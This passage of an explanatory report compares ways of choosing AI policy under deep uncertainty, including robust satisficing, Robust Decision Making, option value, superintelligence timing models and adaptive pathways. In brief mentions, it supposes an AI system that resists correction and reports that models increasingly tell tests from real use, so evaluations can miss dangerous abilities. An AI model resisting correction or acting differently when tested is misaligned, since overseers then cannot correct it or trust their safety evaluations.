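A government that cannot decide which of these calculations to trust can look for a policy that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is best in none. Analysts call such a policy *robust*. They measure robustness in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which policy a government adopts.

### What "robust" can mean

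One approach, *robust satisficing*, is to set a standard for a good enough outcome and choose the policy that meets it in the most futures. Satisficing means seeking an outcome that meets a standard instead of the best possible one. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends robust satisficing over maximising expected value wherever nobody can meaningfully state the probabilities.

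The invented payoffs from the previous section show how much a policy's robustness depends on the standard it must meet. In the ordinary, controllable and dangerous futures, Permit yields 10, 100 and −80, Restrict yields 4, 38 and −20, and Halt yields 0 in all three. The table below gives the number of these futures in which each policy meets a given standard.

| Standard | Permit | Restrict | Halt | Passes most often |
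|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of at least −50 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Restrict and Halt |
| Payoff of at least 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Halt |
| Payoff of at least 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Permit |
| Regret of at most 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Permit and Halt |
| Regret of at most 70 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Restrict |

A minister whose standard is to do no worse than under a halt chooses Halt, and one who wants a gain of at least 5 chooses Permit, although the two agree on every payoff. Restrict wins outright only if the standard is a limit on regret, set at 62 points or more but below 80, rather than a minimum payoff. Counting the futures in which a policy meets the standard also ignores how badly it fails in the others. Permit fails in one future out of three whether it loses 80 points there or 80 million.

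RAND's analysts usually measure regret. Their 2003 book defines a robust strategy as one with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures and different ways of valuing outcomes. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) found no account of how small the regret must be, so decision-makers presumably have to set the limit themselves.

Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed a different measure of robustness in his *info-gap decision theory*. The analyst starts from a best guess *u* of an uncertain quantity and sets the payoff *r* that a policy has to deliver. The policy's robustness is the largest distance *h* such that it still yields at least *r* whenever the true value is within *h* of *u*. The government chooses the policy with the largest *h*.

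Suppose the minister's best guess is that AI has a 10% probability of turning dangerous, with the two harmless futures equally likely, and a policy must have an expected value of at least 5. Permit meets this requirement if the probability of danger is at most 37%, and Restrict if it is at most 39%. The minister's guess can therefore be 27 percentage points too low under Permit and 29 under Restrict, which makes Restrict slightly more robust. If the minister raises the requirement to 10, the limits fall to 33% for Permit and 27% for Restrict, and Permit becomes more robust. Halt meets neither requirement.

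The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has long criticised info-gap theory because the analyst searches only outwards from an initial guess and stops at the first failure. Under deep uncertainty that guess may be badly wrong. Suppose a ministry using info-gap theory guesses that transformative AI will arrive in 2040. One plan works if it arrives between 2034 and 2046 and fails otherwise. Another works for every year from 2027 to 2100 except 2045 and 2046, when its funding lapses. The narrow plan tolerates an error of six years and the broad plan only four, so the ministry chooses the narrow plan, which works in 13 of the 74 years, over the broad one, which works in 72. An initial guess of 2060 would have reversed the choice.

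Since forecasters keep revising their dates for AGI, a plan should not depend on any one date. An analyst can repeat the search from several guesses, but that is close to testing plans across many futures, as analysts do in Robust Decision Making.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around the turn of the millennium, partly in response to an old dispute about computer models. In 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands and a British fleet set out to retake them, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who worked with combat simulations to predict the war before it began. The modellers declined because they believed their models offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from an untrustworthy model.

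Steven Bankes, who co-wrote RAND's 2003 book, distinguished two kinds of model in 1993. Some combine all the known facts into a substitute for the real world and have to predict well. *Exploratory models* only compute what follows from a given set of assumptions. By running an exploratory model thousands of times on different assumptions, an analyst can learn which assumptions a plan depends on without knowing which are true. Lempert's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) accordingly describes the aim of RDM as better decisions, not better predictions. RAND applies the method to water planning, energy and coastal protection, according to its *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025).

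Robust Decision Making starts with four lists, known by the letters XLRM: uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control (X); levers, or actions the decision-maker can take (L); relationships that connect these to results, usually a computer model (R); and measures of success (M). RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, about a large water supplier, includes population, water use, the climate and groundwater yields among the uncertainties.

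An invented example from AI policy illustrates the remaining steps. A government plans to require safety tests before developers release powerful AI systems, and it needs four years to build the body that will run them. It doesn't know in which year, from 1 to 10, a system will first gain a dangerous ability, or how many quarters, from 1 to 10, a rival state's developers trail behind. Combining these gives 100 possible futures. If the ability appears before the testing body is ready and the rival is no more than five quarters behind, the government gives in to pressure and allows the system's release without testing. If the rival is only one quarter behind, it gives in even when the body is ready. The plan fails in any future where a dangerous system is released untested.

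Analysts run the plan through all 100 futures and find that it fails in 26. In 20 of these, the ability appears in the first four years and the rival is at most five quarters behind. In the other six, the ability appears later and the rival is one quarter behind.

Real studies have too many uncertainties to test every combination. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early RDM study by Robalino and Lempert, who compared taxes and subsidies as ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 varied futures consistent with economic theory and data. All the futures reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000, but projected mid-21st-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

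The next step is *scenario discovery*, in which an algorithm searches for a simple description of the futures where a plan fails. The description is usually a "box", which sets a range for each of a few inputs. Analysts judge a box by its *coverage*, the share of all failures that lie inside it, and its *density*, the share of futures inside it that are failures. In the invented example, the box "rival within five quarters" contains 50 futures, including all 26 failures, so its coverage is 100% and its density 52%. Adding the condition "ability appears within four years" shrinks the box to 20 futures, all failures, which raises density to 100% but lowers coverage to 77%.

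Analysts also want boxes simple enough to remember, but simplifying a box usually reduces both its coverage and its density. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to software for finding such boxes, gives an example with 882 model runs, of which 89 are of interest. The algorithm finds a box with a density of 100%, but the box is defined by limits on six inputs and covers only 51% of the runs of interest.

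Helgeson describes a study in which Groves and Lempert accepted the opposite compromise. They ran a model of urban water demand in southern California 500 times, varying 16 inputs, and chose two boxes defined by only three of them. The plan provided too little water in one box, "Rapid Growth", and too much in the other, "Soft Landing". The boxes covered 75% of the failures and had densities of 63% and 61%, so more than a third of the runs inside them were successes.

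Once people know where a plan fails, they can try to improve it. Suppose the government pays extra to have its testing body ready within one year. The plan then fails in 14 futures instead of 26. In ten of the 14, the rival is one quarter behind, and faster construction cannot help. Officials might then look for a policy lever missing from their first list, such as an agreement with the rival state on testing, and the analysts would run the futures again. The analysts also have to repeat scenario discovery for each new candidate, because a box describes the failures of only one plan.

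Finally, the analysts set out the trade-offs and leave the choice to the decision-makers. Suppose building faster carries a penalty of 2 points and an untested release a penalty of 50. Building faster prevents failure in the 12 futures in which the ability appears in years two to four and the rival is two to five quarters behind. It is worthwhile if the probability of that combination is above 4%, so the minister has to judge only whether it is. Robalino and Lempert presented their results in a similar way. They found that taxes and subsidies together were the better choice if there was a moderate or high probability both of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about how people learn about new technology and how its costs fall.

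### A water agency in southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of southern California. A research brief by Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) summarises RAND's work on the agency's long-term plan, and VerdeXchange News' *RAND Releases Report* reprints much of it. In 2005 the agency got just over half its water from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. It planned to use 75% more groundwater by 2025 and to recycle about 70,000 acre-feet of wastewater (86 million cubic metres), more than six times as much as before.

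The agency was confident that the plan would work in the climate of the past but had not considered how climate change might affect it. Projections from 21 climate models suggested that summers would be between 0.1 and 2°C warmer by 2030. Winter precipitation might rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The team fed weather sequences based on these projections into a simulation of the region's water. It also varied other assumptions, including how soon the recycling programme would reach its targets, how much rain would seep into the ground and what imported water would cost. It measured the cost of supplying water and covering shortages up to 2040, and looked for futures where this cost exceeded a set ceiling.

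The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, but it exceeded the ceiling in nearly 120 of 200 futures in which precipitation declined. Using scenario discovery, the team found that high costs were likely only if three conditions held together: a large drop in precipitation, a large effect of climate change on imports, and less water seeping into the main groundwater basin.

RAND compared the plan with eight variants. Four added measures immediately and then stayed fixed. The other four let the agency capture more storm water and save more water later if its five-year average reserve fell below a threshold. Taking every measure immediately removed almost all the failures. Allowing these updates to the original plan cut failures from about 120 to 30, and combining early measures with updates cut them further.

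The agency also expected many local measures to cost less than imported water, so acting early would reduce both its risk and its costs. The main reasons for holding back were the staff time and political goodwill that an ambitious programme would use up, which the model did not include.

The team chose its futures to cover the range of plausible assumptions efficiently, not in proportion to how likely each future was, so the drop from 120 to 30 does not mean that the risk of failure fell by three-quarters.

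### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

Supporters of RDM usually distrust relying on a single set of probabilities, but Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether counting futures relies on one anyway. They cite a 1972 paper in which Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured a decision's robustness by the share of acceptable outcomes it left open. Rosenhead and his colleagues acknowledged that this was equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and assigning acceptable ones a value of 1 and the rest 0.

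The result of counting therefore depends on how someone divides up the futures, as it does with equal weights. With a regret limit of 10, Permit and Halt each pass in two of the three futures in the payoff table. If an adviser splits the dangerous future into accidents and deliberate misuse, with the same payoffs in both, Halt passes in three of the four futures and Permit still passes in two.

Analysts can avoid this by counting sets of probabilities instead of futures, which the 2003 book also allows. A policy is then robust if its expected value is acceptable under most of the probabilities that fit the evidence. Suppose the minister's advisers put the probability of danger anywhere between 10% and 40%, and the minister requires an expected value of at least 5. Permit meets this requirement on 90% of that range and Restrict on 97%.

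But to say that a policy passes on "most" of a range, we need some way to measure parts of the range, and this looks like a probability about probabilities. Savage objected that these two layers reduce to a single probability. Someone who thinks the chance of danger is equally likely to be 10% or 40% has, in effect, a single estimate of 25%, and could maximise expected value with that.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply. A probability measure applies to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and the advisers' estimates may not form such a set, because there may be no single correct estimate among them. The philosopher James Joyce argues that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, the right response is often an equally incomplete opinion. On this view, the whole range of estimates expresses what the evidence supports, and the share of the range on which a policy passes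 is more like the share of a committee that approves the policy than like a probability.

They are unsure how many people this reply will persuade. Researchers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that one of them is correct. The reply also doesn't help in the more common kind of RDM study, where analysts count futures, because exactly one future will come true.

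The objection weakens any claim that one policy is more robust than another because it passes in more futures. It weakens scenario discovery less, because analysts can find that a testing plan fails when a rival is one quarter behind without judging how likely that is. The coverage and density figures still depend on which futures the analysts ran.

### Why aim for good enough

A government that cares about robustness could still want the best option rather than one that is good enough. The *domain criterion* selects the option that is best under the largest share of possible probabilities. Martin Starr proposed it in the 1960s, and it influenced RDM. If the probability of danger lies between 10% and 40%, the criterion selects Permit, which has the highest expected value up to 36%, or on 87% of the range. If the minister only requires an expected value of at least 5, Restrict is the better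 choice because it meets that standard on slightly more of the range than Permit does.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by comparing each set of probabilities to a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter backs only its favourite option, as in most elections. Suppose 60% of the voters favour a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies and 40% favour a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If officials offer two versions of the combined policy, one with larger subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly between them, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins with 40%.

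Robust satisficing works like *approval voting*, in which voters back every option they find acceptable. Most voters who accept one version of the combined policy would accept the other, so splitting it in two does not make the tax win. This matters in AI policy because officials could write a licensing rule for developers in dozens of ways, and the number of drafts should not decide whether licensing ranks above a halt.

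The defence works only if the standard is a fixed level of payoff. If the standard is a limit on regret, adding an option can change which of the others are acceptable, a fault it shares with minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject regret, the measure RDM analysts usually prefer. The 2003 book defends regret by arguing that today's decision-makers do not want their choices to look foolish in hindsight, but Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern much less weight. They add that catastrophes are bad in absolute terms. If the greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

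A fixed standard can rule out some policies and still leave more than one. If the minister sets the standard at −50 to exclude a catastrophe, Restrict and Halt meet it in every future, but Permit fails in at least one. Mogensen and Thorstad would allow a choice between the remaining policies on other grounds, such as discarding a dominated option, but neither Restrict nor Halt dominates the other.

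Mogensen and Thorstad concede that showing approval voting is better than ordinary voting does not show that it is the best method. They think the strongest obstacle to their defence is that other methods need no standard of acceptability. RDM's record can't settle the question either, because researchers have studied how decision-makers use and perceive its tools, but nobody has yet seen the long-run results of the decisions.

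### What researchers have done for AI policy

No published study appears to have applied the full method to AI policy. People concerned with AI safety have been proposing it since 2023, and one who proposed it again in 2026 knew of nobody doing the work. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM to governments deciding which capabilities to build for AI emergencies. It argues that any broad set of AI scenarios will produce a far longer list of useful capabilities than a government can afford, so officials should favour those that are valuable in many futures and those that offer cheap protection against the worst ones. It also warns that without a regular process, officials are likely to react to whichever risk has their attention at the time.

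Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a different method to run a large computer search over AI policies. They studied three harms that generative AI could cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For political manipulation, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force. A model adjusted to match the public's ratings scored how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. An algorithm then searched for combinations that did well on harm reduction, cost and public support.

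The search produced only a few cheap and popular measures when the three aims had equal weight, and many more measures when harm reduction had priority. The team varied these weights but tested every combination of measures against the same three stories for each harm. Analysts using RDM would also vary the futures to find the conditions under which a combination fails. As Barnett and colleagues point out, the scores measure how much harm people perceive in a story, not how much harm a policy would prevent.

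A full study would need a model of how AI development responds to policy. The policy levers might include tests before release, security against theft, limits on publishing the most capable models, caps on the computing power used for training, and a halt. The uncertainties might include how much AI speeds up AI research, how often tests miss a dangerous ability, how closely rivals follow, and whether they would keep an agreement. Analysts would report deaths, incomes, concentration of power and personal freedom separately, because people disagree about how to weigh them. They could also test every policy under each rival model of AI progress without deciding which model is right.

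Such a study could easily mislead. Robalino and Lempert could check their futures against 50 years of economic data and still had a tenfold range. An AI model would have much less evidence to constrain it, so experts would have to set the range for each input. Helgeson points out that the wider the range, the more likely an input is to appear in the boxes that describe failure. A finding that everything depends on the speed of AI progress might reflect only how little the experts knew about it. If they capped that speed too low, every policy might pass.

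Running more futures does not help with possibilities the model leaves out, such as the theft of an AI system. Participants in an RDM study can add futures and policies as they go, and Mogensen and Thorstad agree that this reduces the problem, but some possibilities will always be missing. The system being modelled may also change in response to the plan. Rainfall does not depend on a water agency's plans, but a developer that knows the threshold for testing can train a system just below it, and a rival state can speed up when it sees a halt coming.

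These problems matter most if a government treats the share of futures in which a policy passes as its chance of success. They matter less for narrower questions, such as how quickly a testing body must be ready. If several groups with different models of AI progress all found that the plan failed whenever the body took more than two years to build, a minister would have good reason to build it within two years, even if none of the models was accurate.

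## Irreversible steps and the value of learning before acting

A minister who is unsure about the future may not have to make a permanent choice today. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied projects that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. They showed that a government that builds now loses the chance to decide later with better information, and that it should count this loss as a cost of building even if it is indifferent to risk. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

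### What knowledge is worth

The invented payoffs from the earlier sections show how large this value can be. In the ordinary, controllable and dangerous futures, Permit yields 10, 100 and −80, Restrict yields 4, 38 and −20, and Halt always yields 0. If each future is equally likely and the government must make a permanent choice now, Permit is best, with an average payoff of 10. Suppose the government halts AI development for a while, learns which future is coming and then chooses. It permits development in the ordinary and controllable futures and keeps the halt in the dangerous one, for an average of (10 + 100 + 0) / 3 = 36.7. Knowing the future before choosing is worth 36.7 − 10 = 26.7.

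All of this value comes from learning whether AI will turn dangerous. Learning only whether AI will stay ordinary or become transformative has no value here, because Permit has the highest average either way. The minister should therefore fund research on whether people can control advanced AI before funding better forecasts of when it will arrive.

The value of learning also depends on the odds and on the quality of the evidence. If the dangerous future has a probability of 10% and the other two are equally likely, knowledge is worth 8 points, because it saves 80 points one time in ten. If all three futures are again equally likely, a test that misses a quarter of dangerous systems but never raises a false alarm is worth 20 points, compared with 26.7 for perfect knowledge.

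The calculation assumes that the knowledge arrives before the government has to choose. If the chance of that is only one in four, waiting gains 6.7 points on average, and it is a mistake if the delay loses more than that.

It also assumes that waiting closes no options. Suppose a rival state takes the lead during the halt, so that controllable AI is worth only 20 points to the government instead of 100. The average after learning is then (10 + 20 + 0) / 3 = 10, the same as permitting the work at once, so there is no gain from learning. The average is also 10 if the rival releases the dangerous system during the halt, because the loss of 80 then happens anyway.

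Waiting is worth much less if the government can later withdraw permission. If it could do so at the first sign of danger and lose only 8 points instead of 80, permitting the work at once would average 34 points. Waiting would average only 2.7 points more.

### Steps that nobody can take back

Some steps towards advanced AI are permanent. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), anyone can keep a copy and no later law will retrieve them all. If people lost control of an AI system that could resist correction, they could not go back and choose again. A company or faction that used AI to seize power could also stop anyone from reversing the decision that let it do so. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give a more ordinary example in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*: schools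 may be unable to stop pupils using chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

Delay also causes permanent losses. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and if advanced AI would have led to cures, those who die waiting for them cannot be saved later. A state that gives up its technical lead may never regain it. Bostrom also warns that governments may extend a short moratorium into a permanent ban, or may build a powerful apparatus of control to enforce it. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the moratorium, AI capabilities may jump when it ends.

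Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that postponing superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also leaves more time for threats such as engineered organisms to destroy humanity before a safe superintelligence could help prevent it. On this view, delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks.

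Climate policy poses a similar problem, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simple model in which waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. For AI, the choice depends on how fast researchers learn to control these systems compared with how fast developers make them more dangerous.

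### The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission in the early days of motoring that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would be enough and advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply.

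The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about technology becoming entrenched, but rules can become entrenched too, so acting early does not necessarily keep options open.

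Bengio and colleagues also report that waiting may not improve the evidence. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so pre-release tests can miss a dangerous ability. If that trend continues, a government that waits a year for better evidence may get less reliable test results.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists have modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful, and have reached opposite conclusions. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Each sector using the technology would then suffer damage of one to five times its output, and half of these sectors could not switch back.

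The chance that a disaster is still to come falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Society learns this as time passes, however few sectors have switched, so delaying adoption doesn't slow this learning. The best policy is to let sectors switch gradually, starting with those that a disaster would hurt least. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

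In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows along with its abilities. The model's planner discounts the future by 4% a year, so a permanent loss that grows by *g* a year has a present value of 1 / (0.04 − *g*) times its first-year size. That is about 71 times at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces there, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

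The 60-year result therefore depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate. The model breaks down once growth reaches 4%, so it cannot describe the 30% growth that *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about the dangers, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

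*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models that possibility. A government chooses how much of the economy adopts AI now and chooses again later. If AI is harmful, the probability that the harm is discovered equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the government learns nothing if it allows no adoption. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" because it amounts to discovering the harm without using the technology.

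The table applies Gans's model to invented numbers. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also does damage of 4 if AI is harmful. The later period counts 90% as much as the present one. Lab research, where available, has a 50% chance of finding any harm before the second choice.

| How the government learns | Can it undo adoption? | Adoption now if harm is 20% likely | Adoption now if harm is 28% likely |
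|---|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 69% | 42% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

A government that learns nothing adopts AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%, where the expected damage equals the benefit. If it learns from use and can reverse course, it adopts AI fully even at 28%. It expects to lose 0.12 in the first period, but it will then know whether AI is safe, and the 72% chance of a safe benefit afterwards is worth 0.65. If it learns from use but cannot reverse course, it adopts AI in only part of the economy, which limits its losses while still letting it learn. If it can learn in the lab but cannot reverse course, it waits.

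The two papers thus disagree mainly about where knowledge comes from, which depends on the harm. Gans points out that lab tests work well for drugs and physical products but may miss effects that depend on how people respond. In schools, for example, AI may reduce pupils' motivation at first but later give them personal tuition. He mostly discusses harms such as misinformation and job losses, which people can notice and then reduce. Learning from use cannot help if the first clear sign of danger is an AI system that nobody can stop. His model assumes that the government gets to choose again, which is in doubt in that case.

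In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments while damage can still be limited, instead of a pause. His model supports this only weakly, since a trial covering 5% of the economy would reveal a harm only 5% of the time. Small trials are worthwhile if they reveal more than their size suggests, for example because researchers watch them closely.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot later scale it back. It may know more about the dangers than the regulator does, and may care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period. As evidence arrives, the regulator resets the cap to the level it would choose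 if it controlled the technology itself. A company that goes more slowly than the cap does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news comes, and the regulator also benefits from that caution.

Among policies with that guarantee, this is also the only one that the regulator never has reason to abandon later. But the guarantee covers only uncertainty about the company. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous and a value for each outcome, and governments facing advanced AI lack both.

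### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence soon counts only the interests of people now alive and compares their life expectancies with and without it. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, launching it now raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which requires *x* to be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

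Launching now may still be worse than launching later, after more safety research. Bostrom calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. These are some of his results without discounting the future.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
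| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The eight-month delay reflects a trade-off between a safer launch and deaths during the wait. If the starting risk is 20%, someone alive today has an 80% chance of benefiting from an immediate launch. A year of safety work that removes a tenth of that risk raises the chance of a successful launch to 82%, but Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies in the meantime. Multiplying 82% by 97.5% gives almost exactly 80%, the same as launching immediately, so only a short wait is worthwhile.

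Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait in these models, because the centuries of extra life count for less. At a 3% discount rate and a starting risk of 50%, a planner should never launch if they expect no safety progress, and should wait 29 years if they expect safety work to remove 1% of the risk each year. If a successful launch would also make life much better than it is now, discounting can shorten the wait.

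Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. In one scenario, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and then much more slowly. The best pause at that point often lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of the cases he models, it is best to build such a system quickly and then pause briefly before fully releasing it.

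His constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. He cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, a third of the rate in his models. The current rate is lower because most people now alive will die decades from now. With this rate, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the right wait is probably somewhat shorter, but still several years.

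Other critics object to counting only people now alive, because most people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and a calculation of life-years leaves out these wishes. Some readers thought the 97% threshold endorsed a bargain in which nearly everyone dies so that a few can live for centuries. Bostrom has answered that the threshold shows only when a launch lengthens the average life, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models allow for people's aversion to such gambles. He does not claim that ethics consists only of counting existing people, but he notes that governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

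Counting future generations changes the best launch time far more than any adjustment to death rates. For them, the main drawback of delay is that some other catastrophe might end humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the yearly improvement in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly risk of such a catastrophe. Suppose that yearly risk is 0.1%. If superintelligence carries a starting risk of 20%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about 29 years. By then the risk from superintelligence is below 1%.

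Bostrom does not derive a policy from his models, because nobody controls the timing and trying to change it may backfire. For example, a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. Others have called for a pause or a ban, often on precautionary grounds.

### What a pause has to produce

If waiting brings no safety progress and the starting risk is 80%, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch immediately without discounting and never to launch at a 3% discount rate. A temporary pause is not worthwhile in either case. A pause has option value only if people learn something from it and can still act on what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar point by modelling companies that are deciding whether to adopt AI and comparing waiting with a small trial. Both keep the option of adopting later, but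 only the trial teaches the company how AI would work in its own business.

Bostrom illustrates the value of learning by adding safety tests to his model. The planner does not know how risky the system is, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. In one of his scenarios, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. The overall gain is at most 3.6%, partly because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and crude. This gain depends on decision-makers being willing to act on the results, which they can make more likely by planning their responses in advance.

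*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much researchers must learn from a pause in AI development. A regulator wants to promise a limit on the monthly risk of losing control of AI and a limit on delay, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In the worked scenario, the most advanced model would carry a risk about 57 times the monthly limit without further safety research, so researchers must halve the risk nearly six times. If a developer devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months and the regulator permits 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

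How a developer uses its computing power during the pause therefore matters as much as the length of the pause. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would stop all work on improving frontier models and use all the computing power to serve customers, which would produce no safety research. Gan instead considers a plan in which the developer first devotes all its computing power to safety and then resumes development. Because available computing power quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can match its original pace of research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

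Gan's version of this plan can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. At the lowest productivity that suffices, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. These figures depend on judgments by the AI Futures Project, including the 75% risk, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the developer needs to spend only 7.5 months on safety before resuming, and customers lose 4.1%. A government considering a pause would therefore benefit from measuring the productivity of safety research before the pause begins.

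## Adaptive policy with signposts, triggers and prepared responses

Under an *adaptive policy*, a government takes modest measures now, decides in advance what evidence would call for stronger ones, such as a pause, and does the slow preparatory work for them early. Like waiting, this preserves option value, but it also settles how the government will respond to what it learns. Much of the method comes from water planning, and London's flood defences show how it works.

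### How London plans for a rising sea

The Thames Barrier is a line of movable gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, closes it when a tide would otherwise spill over the walls upstream. The sea is rising at an uncertain rate, and a replacement would take decades to plan and build. The agency may waste a lot of money if it builds for the worst projection, but London may flood if it builds for the average one.

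The Thames Estuary 2100 plan ties each measure to a water level or a number of barrier closures, and treats dates as estimates. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a general method for making such plans. Planners first define success, for example as a standard of flood protection. For each measure they then find the *adaptation tipping point*, the conditions under which it no longer meets that standard. Those conditions may arrive sooner in one scenario than in another, so a measure's "sell-by date" varies. A rough estimate of that date is enough, for example that a measure will last about 50 years, at least 40 and at most 60.

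Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the tipping points for flood defences on the Thames. The Thames Barrier can close about 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance and make it unreliable. London will also need a better barrier once the water level there with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year exceeds 6.5 metres above the national reference level. For the walls downstream, the limit is 5.24 metres at Southend, near the river's mouth.

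Planners next draw a map of the measures that could take over at each tipping point. It looks like a metro map, with each measure as a line that ends at its tipping point, where planners must switch to another. In an example from Haasnoot and colleagues, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Two of the four available measures would then work for a century in every scenario, and a third would last only about five years. The fourth would last a century except in one scenario, where planners would have to switch again. A scorecard beside the map lists the costs and side effects of each route.

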